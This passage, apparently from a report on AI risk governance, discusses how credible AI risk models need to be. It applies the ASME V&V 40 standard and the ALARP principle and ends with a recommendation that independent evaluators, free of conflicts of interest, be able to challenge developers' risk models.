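The workshop participants also thought that the quality a model needs depends on its use. They thought that enforcing a risk limit may require cautious, upper-end estimates, while choosing between defences may require only the direction of an effect. Many AI risk models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so they may work as lower bounds. If such a model's estimate is sound and exceeds a regulator's limit, the regulator has grounds to act. But an estimate below the limit cannot show that the AI is safe, because the missing scenarios might push the total over it.

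Applying V&V 40 to AI policy would create a difficulty that device makers seldom face. The standard requires more validation when an error would have worse consequences, but models of the worst outcomes are the hardest to validate. A regulator can keep an unproven device off the market until the maker produces better evidence. A government considering emergency oversight of AI has no such safe default. It could waste money on a false alarm or be unprepared for a real emergency, so it has to consider the consequences of both errors.

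*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) offers a more useful comparison for such cases. It uses the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and weighs the expected harm from a model's errors against its benefits and the risks of existing practice. Its example is software that classifies X-ray images of welds. For the timeline model, existing practice might be officials guessing without a model. A poor model could improve on that if it made their assumptions visible, or make things worse if its precise dates gave them false confidence.

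Someone also has to decide how serious the consequences are. *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, contrasts V&V 40 with a NASA standard. NASA prescribes the level of checking for each level of risk, while the committee behind V&V 40 left each organisation to determine its own risk. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) gives a worked example in which a model has a narrow role. It identifies the worst-case size of a knee implant component for the physical fatigue test that follows.

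An AI company deciding whether to release a product would have more room to set a low standard for its own risk model. It could describe the model as one consideration among many, and so claim that modest credibility was enough. The workshop report recommends that independent evaluators be able to challenge developers' risk models, and that no organisation audit a developer it also sells services to.
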